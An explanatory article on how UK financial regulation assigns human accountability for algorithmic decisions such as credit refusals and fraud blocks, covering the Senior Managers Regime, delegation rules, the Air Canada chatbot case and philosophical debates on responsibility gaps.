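# Human accountability for automated decisions in regulated financial institutions

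## Two kinds of human control over an algorithm

Banks, insurers and payment firms use algorithms to decide who gets a loan, how much a policy costs and which payments go through. Human accountability for those decisions means people must answer for how the algorithm works and for what it does to customers. Regulators place that duty on the firm and, in the UK and several other countries, on a named senior individual. This is different from having a member of staff check the algorithm's decisions one at a time, though the two are easy to confuse.

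Humans can control an algorithm through per-decision review or through an accountable person. In per-decision review, a person checks, approves or can change an individual automated decision before it takes effect or soon after. For example, a bank's credit-scoring system may propose refusing a loan, but no refusal reaches the applicant until a loan officer has read the file and agreed. An accountable person is a named individual who must answer for an algorithm's sound operation and its outcomes, whether or not they see any single decision. The executive who runs the bank's payments business, for instance, sees none of the thousands of payments its fraud-detection system blocks each day, but must answer to the regulator if the system starts blocking the wrong ones.

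The bank runs the two systems differently because of the number of payments involved. To use invented figures, if it handles a million payments a day and the fraud system stops one in 200, it blocks 5,000. Checking each of these for five minutes would take about 417 hours, a full working day for some 55 people, while customers waited at tills. Any missed fraud would be among the other 995,000 payments, which nobody would have checked.

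People in the two jobs also catch different mistakes. The loan officer can spot that the system has misread a payslip, but she would struggle to notice that it refuses self-employed applicants twice as often as comparable employees, because she sees one file at a time. The executive can commission an analysis that would reveal this pattern, and can have the system changed or switched off, but he can't help the customer whose card has just failed. A firm may well want both kinds of control, and having one is no evidence that it has the other.

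Both kinds of control appear in the evidence on AI that the House of Commons Treasury Committee gathered in 2025. *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), a briefing by the law firm BCLP, includes some of that evidence. In the Lloyd's insurance market, software sorts incoming business and scores the risks, but human underwriters still make the decisions. In the electronic money sector, models identify suspicious transactions in real time.

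People in the industry use "human in the loop" for either arrangement, so a listener learns very little from the phrase until the speaker specifies which one. In *The Mills Review*, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned, Mills (2026) warned that a firm cannot rely on the phrase and must be able to state what the person does, what they see and when they can step in. Green (2021), writing about algorithms in government, went further and proposed that the main safeguard should be institutional oversight of the algorithm rather than human oversight of its decisions.

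### Accountable, responsible, liable

Accountability, responsibility and legal liability have distinct meanings here, though people often use them almost interchangeably in everyday speech. Accountability means having to give anyone entitled to ask an explanation and justification of what happened, and bearing consequences if the explanation is poor. Responsibility for a task is narrower. It is the job of doing a particular piece of work, such as retraining a model or checking a data feed, and a manager can divide and delegate it. Legal liability is exposure to what a court or regulator can impose, such as damages or a fine.

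Responsibility, accountability and legal liability for a single algorithm can fall on different parties. Suppose a bank licenses a credit model from a software vendor. An engineer at the vendor mishandles the field that records income from self-employment, and over three months the bank refuses several thousand people who could have afforded their loans. The engineer was responsible for the field. The bank's head of retail lending is accountable for the refusals, though she has never met the engineer and could not have found the error by reading the code. The bank itself refused the customers, so it is the obvious target for their legal claims, and it may then try to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract. Correcting the field deals only with the engineer's part, and the head of lending still has to explain why nobody at the bank noticed the error for three months.

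Outside suppliers like the one in that example are common. They provided 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported to regulators in 2026, and 53% of those the firms classed as highly material, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on that year's official survey. Mills held that firms remain responsible for outcomes even when their systems use someone else's model.

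One person can also fall into all three categories. The founder of a small lender may have built the scoring model, run the loan book and signed the regulatory forms. Accountability can turn into personal liability. According to guidance on AI decisions from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a senior manager in a UK firm may face action as an individual if they fail to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control.

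### How an automated decision is made

Most automated decisions in finance follow the same steps, whatever the product: a system turns data into a score, the firm compares the score with a threshold, an action follows, and the customer may appeal. A loan application moves slowly enough to make each step easy to follow.

The data come from the application form, credit reference agencies and often the applicant's account history. They can contain mistakes before any model runs, for instance when an agency links a stranger's unpaid debt to the applicant's address.

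A model then turns the data into a score, typically an estimate of the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. Developers fit the model to the records of past borrowers. Gradient boosting was the most common technique in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, where it accounted for 32% of reported uses. A gradient boosting model adds together many small decision trees, with each new tree fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Such a model can predict well but still be hard to explain to a refused applicant, because no single tree contains the reason for the refusal.

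Someone has to choose the score threshold at which the bank refuses a loan, and that choice is commercial. Suppose the bank earns £300 when a customer repays a loan and loses £2,700 when the customer defaults. If p is the probability of default, the bank's expected gain is (1 − p) × £300 and its expected loss is p × £2,700. The two are equal when p is 10%, so a bank that cared only about expected profit would refuse everyone above 10%. A more cautious bank might set the threshold at 8%. It would refuse more people, including many who would have repaid, without changing the model. A loan officer who reviews individual files has no say in the threshold, but the accountable person has to be able to defend it.

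The simplest systems then approve or refuse each application, but a lender can also set two thresholds and send the applications that fall between them to a person. The software vendor ezbob says its lending platform passes routine, low-risk applications straight through and queues exceptions for the client's underwriters. It says that in some deployments more than 60% of cases pass without a person, with full approvals in under four minutes. Because the lender sets the routing rules, someone at the lender has decided in advance which applications a person will read.

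The last step is the appeal, in which a refused applicant complains or asks for a second look and a member of staff examines the case again. Appeals matter to the firm as well as to the applicant because they are one of the few ways to discover wrongful refusals. A lender learns about its bad approvals when borrowers stop paying, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid. Appeals are a partial record at best, since many people go elsewhere instead.

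A card payment can go through the first four steps in well under a second, so any review of an individual decision has to happen after the payment is blocked, when the customer calls to ask what went wrong.

### The people around the model

Developers build the algorithm, whether they work for the firm or for a supplier. A business owner, such as the head of mortgages or of card payments, wants the algorithm for a purpose, decides how to use it and usually has the most influence over the threshold. Independent validators test it. They did not build it and should lose nothing by reporting that it does not work. Validation is part of model risk management, a firm's system for listing, testing, approving, monitoring and retiring the models it relies on. A senior executive is accountable for the area in which the algorithm operates. The board, above the executive, sets how much risk the firm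 will accept and questions the executives about it. Boards keep that duty when a system is complex or outsourced, according to the *Mills Review*, a commentary on the FCA study by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton.

Firms often arrange these people into "three lines of defence". The first is the staff who run the business, the second is the risk and compliance staff who challenge them, and the third is the internal auditors. This clear division is found mostly in large institutions. Mills found that big firms, and those under prudential supervision, tend to control their algorithms through model risk management, while others rely on more general governance or compliance arrangements.

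Firms' answers to regulators suggest that they still use the term "accountable" loosely. In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms using AI said that one or more people were accountable for their AI framework, meaning the firm's overall rules for the technology. Asked who was accountable for particular uses of AI and their outputs, 72% named executive leadership, 64% named developers and data science teams, and 57% named users in the business. Most firms gave three or more answers. Some of those developers may have to answer for what happens to customers, but it seems likelier that many respondents named people who are only responsible for carrying out a task. If so, the figures overstate how many people at each firm would have to explain themselves after a failure, and they don't show whether the firm has decided who would have to do so first. In the same survey, 46% of firms reported only a "partial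 understanding" of the AI technologies they use, largely because so many came from outside the firm.

### Who supervises, and the Senior Managers Regime

The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, do most of the supervising in the UK. The FCA supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the PRA supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, so a large bank answers to both. The Information Commissioner's Office is separately concerned with the personal data used in credit and fraud models.

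Under the Senior Managers Regime, firms must assign the key areas of their business to named individuals and apply for regulatory approval of each one. A statement of responsibilities records what each individual answers for. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in their area, meaning the steps a person in the role could reasonably be expected to take, and regulators can sanction those who do not. Mills thought this would be particularly useful if firms begin to race each other to adopt AI. A company can come to treat fines as a cost of growth, but a manager whose career is at stake has a reason to object. The regime predates the current wave of AI. As outlined here, it does not depend on the manager seeing individual decisions, but someone must work out whose area an algorithm falls in, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that many people may be involved.

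### How much happens without a person

The most recent official figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys, which the Bank of England again ran jointly with the FCA. DIGIT reported in October 2026 that 196 firms responded and 86% of them were using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators cautioned against reading too much into the trend because the mix of respondents and the survey's scope had changed.

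Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a separate official survey from early 2025, in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. That survey covered a wider population, and across the economy larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted AI. The regulators' respondents lean towards established institutions, with UK banks making up 50 of the 118 in 2024. Internationally, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 81% of the financial firms surveyed had adopted AI, with 40% of industry respondents at an advanced stage. Most sizeable financial firms therefore now use AI, but adoption among small ones is much less clear.

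Using AI is a long way from letting it decide. The 2026 survey put detailed questions to 105 of the firms about AI agents, systems that can take a series of steps towards a goal and operate other software along the way. The answers overlap, since one firm may run several kinds:

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
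| Act with some autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Firms were most cautious where a customer's money was at stake. No more than 9% expected to use agents for activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting their plans for the following year.

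These figures are shares of firms. The latest figures for shares of AI uses are from 2024, when firms said that 55% of their uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those uses were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to have humans oversee critical or ambiguous ones. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of all uses, which matches the 2% in the table only by coincidence, since the two figures measure different things.

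Neither survey counted decisions, which would matter most here. A tool that drafts one report a month and a filter that screens every card payment each count as a single use. The surveys also asked about AI, but firms were automating decisions with fixed rules and simple scorecards long before they used it. For this reason Mills, whose review sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy, separates autonomy from automation. Mills gives the example of a loan assessment that already ran automatically, where adding AI does not change the human role. A bank that replaces an old scorecard with a machine-learning model can truthfully report no increase in autonomy, because nobody reviewed the scorecard's refusals.

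## Why responsibility cannot be handed to an AI system

Regulators cannot hold a scorecard or a machine-learning model accountable for the loans it refuses. A firm that gives a task to software is still responsible for that task.

### Who the rules bind

A bank needs authorisation before it can take deposits, and the authorised company owes the duties that come with its licence. Individuals owe further duties under COCON, the part of the FCA's handbook that sets standards of conduct for people in financial firms. The FCA's *COCON Code of Conduct* (2026) lists the people it covers, starting with approved senior managers. The list also includes an employee who does a senior manager's job without the required approval, so a firm cannot exempt a role from the rules by failing to apply for it.

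UK law does not recognise an AI system as a person, so it cannot hold a licence or own the money to pay a fine. A regulator can ban an individual from the industry, but a ban on a model is only an instruction to the people who run it. Under the FCA's *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules*, a person who refuses without good reason to attend an interview or answer a regulator's questions breaches the duty to be open and cooperative. Investigators could get fluent answers from a chatbot, but it has no duty to be truthful and faces no penalty for being wrong, so someone at the firm would have to vouch for what it produced.

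Regulators would probably gain little if Parliament gave software the legal status of a company. Parliament could in principle do so, since companies are not human either. But when a company is fined, its shareholders lose money, and they can replace the directors. A fine on software would come out of the money a bank had set aside for it, so the bank could limit its exposure by keeping that sum small.

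Under the FCA's guidance, a senior manager may delegate authority over part of the business but not responsibility for it. If responsibility could be delegated, a firm would become less accountable with each process it automated. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA repeated the point for AI agents in November 2026, reminding firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

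### The UK rule on delegation

SC3, the third of the FCA's *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules*, requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that they delegate to "an appropriate person" and oversee that person's work effectively.

Suppose a bank's head of lending hands customer complaints to her deputy. She first needs reasonable grounds for believing that he has the competence, knowledge, skill and time to handle them. For example, the FCA says it would be unreasonable to give a complex problem to a compliance department with only enough staff for day-to-day issues without checking that it could cope. She must then get reports from the deputy, question them, and step in if progress is slow or his explanations do not convince her. She is not automatically at fault if he turns out to be a poor choice. The FCA accepts that a judgement can look wrong in hindsight, and asks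 whether she gave the matter proper thought and reached a reasonable conclusion.

Now suppose she gives the complaints to an AI system. Software is not "an appropriate person", so SC3 does not appear to cover the arrangement. She is still accountable under SC1 and SC2, which require her to take reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under effective control and compliant with regulation, whoever or whatever does the work. She has probably also delegated something to the people who operate the system, and SC3 applies to her choice of them.

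The FCA's tests of a good delegate are harder to apply to an AI system. A bank can check competence fairly well by trying the system on old complaints, but seniority, which the FCA also considers, has no meaning for software. A good track record is weaker evidence than it would be for a human deputy, because a supplier can replace the underlying model overnight without changing the product's name. A deputy may ask for help with a strange case, partly because his job depends on it, whereas a system does so only if someone built it to. A deputy's mistakes are also limited by the number of cases one person can handle, while a faulty model can repeat an error across thousands of cases before the next monthly report.

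Mills found that the Senior Managers Regime works well while AI assists people or makes recommendations. It becomes harder to apply when AI prepares actions for a person to authorise, and hardest when AI acts within set limits and a person monitors the results. He expected that firms would then struggle to show meaningful human control, even though it would still be clear who was accountable.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers a case in which a senior manager approves an AI tool after a successful pilot, despite advice that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly for reasons nobody can yet fix. The average wait for an outcome falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable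 under the current rules.

The FCA's allowance for hindsight helps the manager defend the decision to launch the tool, but it helps less with decisions made after launch. If the firm handles 100,000 cases a year, 5% is 5,000 customers. A manager who learned of the problem after the first 50 and kept the tool running is in a much weaker position than one who paused it.

Official guidance on such cases has been limited. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the examples did little to clarify what regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

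### How outsourcing rules compare

Outsourcing rules may also apply when the software comes from an outside supplier. *The FCA's approach to AI*, a guide from the accountancy firm Buzzacott, cites two chapters of the FCA's handbook, SYSC 8 and SYSC 13. Under SYSC 8, a firm that outsources a critical function remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations, and senior staff may not use the arrangement to delegate their own responsibility. The firm must check that the supplier has the ability and capacity to do the work, and must keep enough expertise to supervise it. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act applies the same principle to technology suppliers.

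These rules suit software better than SC3 does, because a firm can assess a service's capacity and performance without treating it as a colleague. But they are written for services from a supplier that the firm can question, sue or replace. A bank that builds its own model has no such supplier and has to rely on its general duty of control.

The Treasury can designate a technology provider as a "critical third party", which brings its services to the financial sector under the regulators' oversight. Mills notes that this oversight complements but does not replace the firm's own responsibilities.

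### Moffatt v Air Canada

Air Canada once argued that it was not responsible for its own chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36. Air Canada then refused a partial refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to the page containing that policy.

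In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". That description was his, though people often retell the case as if Air Canada had openly made the claim. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which interest and fees raised to $812.02.

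The decision does not bind UK courts. Air Canada also never explained its reasoning, so the tribunal did not hear the strongest version of the argument. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called the result an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Using a human agent instead would hardly have helped the airline, since companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. However, Moffatt won because the airline had been careless, so the case does not settle whether a company would be liable if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still misled someone.

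### Giving reasons and facing sanctions

Legislators could rewrite all these rules, but there is also a philosophical argument against treating software as answerable. Someone who answers for an act must be able to give reasons for it and be open to sanction if the reasons are poor. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes two senses in which people call someone responsible. The person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or is a proper target for reactions such as resentment, censure and praise.

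A credit model can list the factors that lowered an applicant's score, such as a short credit history. These factors explain what caused the score, but they do not justify a policy of refusing people with short credit histories. Only someone at the bank can defend that policy. A language model could write a defence, but it might bear no relation to what produced the refusal, and the bank is not committed to it until a person adopts it.

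Sanctions are also hard to apply to an AI system. A fine or a ban deters people because they have something to lose. The "rewards" and "penalties" that engineers use in training are numbers for adjusting the model. Retraining a faulty model is a repair, which people have to decide to carry out. This argument rests on the assumption that today's systems have no interests that punishment could harm. If a later system did have such interests, punishing it might make sense, but the bank would still have put it in charge of loans.

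### The responsibility gap

Even if software cannot answer for a decision, there may be no person whom it is fair to blame. Matthias described this as the "responsibility gap." His premise was that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they have control, which means they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the operator is therefore responsible for the consequences when it works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.

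Machines that learn make responsibility harder to assign. Matthias imagined an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive, who misses an important meeting, waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The delay is not a defect in the usual sense either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that in a growing number of cases nobody has enough control to take responsibility. Society could give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

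He also considered having an expert check each output and take responsibility for it. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He pointed out that nobody would need the system if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. A bank whose fraud system blocks 5,000 payments a day would face a similar problem if an expert had to review each decision.

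Many credit models learn from past records and then stay fixed until developers retrain them, so a bank can test the same model it will use. A fraud system that keeps adjusting itself to live payments is closer to Matthias's example of the lift.

### Denying the gap, or filling it

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, because a person made an earlier decision to use the system. If a lift that learns from its mistakes strands an executive, nobody chose that outcome, but somebody chose to install the lift. Similarly, a bank that lets a model refuse loans, knowing that it will turn away some good customers, has made a choice that it can be asked to defend. The power to refuse a loan belongs to the bank, even when the bank uses a model to exercise it.

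Matthias conceded part of this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He added that there might have been no safer system to choose. Banks seldom have that excuse, because they can usually keep the old scorecard, limit the model to small loans or pay for more underwriters.

He was also too quick to dismiss statistics. He argued that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors, and so does not help settle who is responsible. That may be true when one executive is stranded in a lift. But even if a head of lending cannot predict which applicant the model will wrongly refuse, she can investigate how often it wrongly refuses applicants, and whom, and decide whether the bank should accept those errors. She controls those things, so it is fair to ask her about them.

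Others accept that a responsibility gap exists and propose filling it by agreement. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), writing about military robots, proposed "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does, even with no other causal link to the act. Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, favour personal responsibility for managers in finance because it would stop firms from pleading that an AI system was a "black box" that nobody understood. They would support this with checks on AI systems, requirements that firms be able to explain them, and review committees. They call this putting the human in the loop, meaning that a human is accountable for the system.

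UK senior managers must take reasonable steps, but they do not guarantee good results. Some customers will therefore be harmed even though everyone took proper care. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that, just as, in another of Matthias's examples, nobody is to blame when a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars. He observed that society bears the cost of such accidents. In banking, the firm that profits from the system is a better candidate to bear it. As long as the firm compensates the customer and the executive explains what happened, it seems tolerable that nobody is to blame.

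### The moral crumple zone

Accepting responsibility in advance does not give anyone control, and a person without control can become a scapegoat. Madeleine Elish made this objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the human in an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame fell on the operators, although a misleading indicator light had suggested that an open valve was closed.

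Elish was writing about people at the controls, whose nearest equivalents in a bank are the staff who review alerts all day. An analyst who has five minutes for each payment and cannot see how the model works is easy to blame. Naming a senior executive is partly a way to protect that analyst, because the regulator can then question someone who decided how many analysts to hire.

Executives can also become scapegoats. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes Mills as writing that firms and individuals remain accountable even where aspects of a model's behaviour "sit outside their direct control". The Treasury Committee heard evidence that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque AI tools, and Addleshaw Goddard doubts that it is always realistic to examine a supplier's closed system in detail.

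Elish's objection succeeds if a firm puts a manager in charge of such a tool, gives her no means of testing or stopping it, and blames her before the regulator when it fails. The reasonable-steps test partly protects her, since the regulator has to consider what she could have done, but it helps her little if her only sensible step was to turn down the job. Naming nobody would not solve the problem, because the firm could then blame the analyst. It would be better to name only people who have the means to do the job.

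### What the accountable person needs

The FCA already expects the senior manager responsible for a firm's compliance function to ensure that the function has the necessary authority, resources, expertise and access to information. Someone accountable for an algorithm needs much the same things.

A manager who answers for an algorithm has authority over it only if she can delay its launch, change the threshold for refusals and switch it off without asking a colleague whose bonus depends on keeping it running. If a parent company abroad or a central technology team makes those decisions, the firm has probably named the wrong person, or at least too few people. In its guidance on harassment at work, the FCA accepts that a manager's authority to act may be relevant, as may whether someone elsewhere in the group sets the policy. Managers who answer for algorithms should get the same allowance.

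The FCA recognises that managers are unlikely to be experts in every part of a complex business, but it expects them to understand the risks and to seek an independent opinion where they and their staff lack the expertise. A manager responsible for a credit model does not have to read its code, but she should know which decisions it makes, which customers it serves worst and what the first signs of trouble would be. If the supplier will not disclose enough for anyone to tell her these things, she has good reason not to use the model for important decisions.

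She also needs people to test the system and monitor its results, and enough time to read their reports. When a post is vacant and a firm cannot arrange adequate cover, the FCA suggests that limiting or suspending the activity may be appropriate. The same approach makes sense for an algorithm that nobody has time to supervise.

Take the head of lending whose bank wrongly refused several thousand self-employed applicants over three months because of a supplier's error. If she received monthly refusal rates by employment type and never read them, it is fair to blame her. If she asked for those figures and the finance director would not pay for them, much of the blame belongs to him, though she should have taken the matter to the board or restricted the model's use. If she took over in the final week, the regulator can fairly expect her to explain the failure and put it right, but her predecessor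 has to answer for the months before.

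## Choosing and naming the accountable person

UK regulators have never created a senior role for AI, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that this leaves each firm to decide who is accountable for it. When an algorithm makes decisions about customers, the better choice is usually the executive who would answer for those decisions if staff made them, rather than the more obvious candidate, the executive who runs the firm's computer systems.

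### The roles available in a UK firm

UK regulators assign numbers to the senior jobs in firms, which they call "senior management functions" (SMFs). The chief operations officer, who is normally responsible for technology, holds SMF24, and the chief risk officer holds SMF4. An executive who runs an area that no other function covers, as a head of lending might, can hold SMF18, the "other overall responsibility" function.

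A firm must also give each of a list of "prescribed responsibilities", such as responsibility for its policies against financial crime, to one of its senior managers. The list does not include AI. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) says the most important consideration in allocating these duties is whether the candidate is the most senior employee or officer responsible for managing the area. The same test is a sensible way to choose who is accountable for an algorithm.

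Smaller firms have fewer senior management functions. Under the FCA Handbook's *SYSC 27.8 Definitions of the FCA certification functions*, the chief risk officer of a "core" firm, one in the FCA's middle tier, does not hold a senior management function unless she is also an executive director. Otherwise, she comes under the certification regime, in which the firm, rather than a regulator, vouches for staff below senior manager level whose work could do significant harm. A small lender that puts its chief risk officer in charge of a credit model may therefore have named someone whom the FCA has never approved and who has no statement of responsibilities.

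### From a list of algorithms to a name

The firm should start by listing every algorithm that makes a decision or strongly influences one. The list should include fixed rules and old scorecards as well as AI, because a wrongful refusal does the same harm whichever method produced it. It should also include features in bought-in software, which staff may not think of as algorithms. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), advise firms to map their uses of AI against the examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published in October, and they expect closer supervision. Each use of a software product needs its own line, because a single fraud platform may screen card payments, new accounts and insurance claims, and a different executive may answer for each.

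The next step is to write down what each algorithm does to a customer, a market or the firm's own money. For a model that estimates an applicant's income, the effect to record is the refusal that follows from a low estimate. This step often groups systems that the technology department lists separately, since one refusal may depend on an income model, a fraud check and a scorecard.

The firm can then look for the senior manager who is already accountable for that outcome. Credit applications, insurance claims and complaints all have such a manager, as Addleshaw Goddard points out, and automating the work does not move it to another department.

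Overlaps between executives' responsibilities are harder to settle. Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that a senior manager could escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT and risk, so several executives may be answerable for different parts of the same failure. A firm can test its arrangements against a few invented failures, such as a data feed breaking on a Friday evening, a supplier changing its model without warning, or complaints from one town doubling. For each one, the executives should agree who is told first, who decides what to do and who tells the regulator. If they name two people for the same decision, or no one, responsibility for it is still unsettled.

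After choosing the accountable person, the firm writes the duty into her statement of responsibilities and checks that she can carry it out. It should test this in a rehearsal where she orders the algorithm stopped, to see whether the operations staff comply or call someone else for permission. If they call someone else, the firm should change their instructions or make the person they called accountable instead. Otherwise, she could be blamed for the failures of a system she has little control over, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

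A firm needs to review who is accountable for an algorithm whenever the algorithm gets a new use, moves from advising people to deciding alone, or loses its accountable person. Accountability is especially likely to lapse when that person leaves. Since April 2026, a firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager has had 12 weeks to apply for a replacement's approval, and the stand-in can stay in the role until the regulator decides. The FCA applies the senior manager conduct rules to stand-ins, but someone still has to tell them which algorithms they are now responsible for.

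### Business head, operations chief or risk chief

The business head controls most of what matters to the customer, including the threshold, and can offer refused applicants an alternative. She also has the clearest conflict of interest, because her results may improve if the model approves more loans or collects debts more aggressively. That conflict is a good reason both to have someone independent check her work and to make her accountable for it. If another executive were accountable, she could profit from a loose threshold while he had to explain the consequences.

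Addleshaw Goddard expects that in many firms attention will fall on the chief operations officer, who knows the suppliers, sees systems across the whole firm and can tell whether a fault in one is likely to affect another. But the chief operations officer seldom decides who should get a loan, and may have no view on whether a refusal rate is fair. This officer is the right choice when the harm comes from running the system, for example when a routing algorithm sends payments to a data centre that is down.

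A chief risk officer is independent of the lending business, but she would lose that independence if she were the accountable person. Her staff usually validate the firm's models, and they would find it awkward to report that their own boss's model does not work. Some banks already have this problem because the team that builds the credit scorecards reports to the chief risk officer. At those banks she may well be the most senior person managing the lending decision, so naming anyone else would be misleading. The bank should then have the model validated by people who report to another executive, or move the scorecard team out of her department.

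For most customer decisions, the business head should be accountable for the outcome. The operations chief should answer for the systems and data, and the risk chief for the testing.

### The argument over a dedicated AI executive

In October 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA asked in discussion paper DP5/22 whether a new prescribed responsibility for AI would help. Firms would have had to assign the responsibility to a senior manager, but not necessarily create a new job. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), a feedback statement, summarised 54 responses to the paper.

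Most respondents to the question opposed making one person responsible for a firm's AI. Several said that a firm uses AI in too many ways for one person to be responsible for them all, or that existing responsibilities already cover those uses. Many wanted accountability to stay with "local owners" in the business, and some objected that the rule would single out one technology when regulators try to be neutral between technologies. Two feared that it would overburden the chief operations officer, who would be most likely to get the responsibility. Supporters said that the duty would give firms an incentive to take accountability for AI seriously, and two of them liked the idea of a single point of contact for regulators.

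Banks made up about a fifth of the respondents and industry bodies almost a quarter, and both have an interest in avoiding new personal duties. Most respondents also thought that firms' governance was already adequate for AI or was becoming so, which is hard to reconcile with several of them asking the regulators to clarify where accountability for AI outcomes sits within a firm.

Even so, the opponents had the better arguments. An executive who answered for lending models, fraud filters and a customer chatbot could not know any of them as well as the people who run those businesses. The technology-neutral objection also matters in practice. Suppose a bank replaces an old scorecard with a machine-learning model. Under a dedicated AI role, accountability for loan refusals might pass from the head of lending to the AI executive, although the customers, the threshold and the harm from a mistake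 would be the same. The head of lending would then have less reason to worry about the model, which weakens the supporters' point about incentives. The concern about overburdening the chief operations officer is a weaker argument, because it shows only that he would be the wrong person to choose.

A central executive still has a role, because no business head can see whether several departments depend on the same supplier or whether another department has left a model off the list. *AI governance for financial services firms*, a law-firm briefing on a forum that the Bank and the FCA ran with industry, suggested that firms consider giving one senior manager overall responsibility for AI if their use of it is mature enough and a candidate has the skills. It also recommended making the executives whose businesses use the models accountable for the models' decisions. Some respondents to DP5/22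 favoured a central AI function, others favoured local accountability, and the feedback statement noted that a firm could have both. The combination works if the head of AI is accountable for the list, the common standards and the shared suppliers, and the business heads are accountable for what happens to customers.

AI agents could strengthen the case for a central role. An agent that takes a customer's complaint, checks a loan account and issues a refund crosses three executives' areas in a few minutes, and the firm may struggle to say which of them was accountable for the outcome. The simplest remedy is to name the executive responsible for the service the customer asked for. If many agents began to work across areas, it might become more accurate to name a single executive for all of them.

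The FCA and PRA told the Treasury Committee that they saw no need for a dedicated senior management function for AI. In June 2026 the FCA said it would rely on existing frameworks and not introduce new regulations for AI, FOW (2026) reported. The Mills Review left the Senior Managers Regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, although the law firm expects clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous AI. None of the responses to the review argued for changing the accountability model, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that stakeholders still object to making senior managers answer for systems they do not fully understand, and that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect them to understand. A dedicated executive would not remove that burden, because that person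 would have to understand every system in the firm.

Only companies covered by the regime can have an accountable person named under it. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, and the regulator has said AI could blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity, Professional Adviser reported. If an unregulated company offers an agent that moves people's savings, the FCA has to decide whether the company needs a licence before it can ask which executive is accountable.

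### The precedent in algorithmic trading

UK rules already single out certain individuals who work on trading algorithms. The FCA Handbook treats certain jobs in algorithmic trading, where software places or manages orders with little or no human involvement, as a certification function. The function covers anyone who approves the deployment of a trading algorithm, an amendment to one, or a combination of algorithms. It also covers anyone who decides whether an algorithm complies with regulation and trading venues' rules, or who has significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of that compliance. This compliance work includes testing, such as validation and stress testing.

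Connecting an algorithm that already trades on one exchange to another exchange counts as a new deployment. An algorithm that is still in development is not deployed, but one that is available to trade is, even if it has not yet placed an order because the right market conditions have not arisen. All of this also applies to algorithms bought from a supplier.

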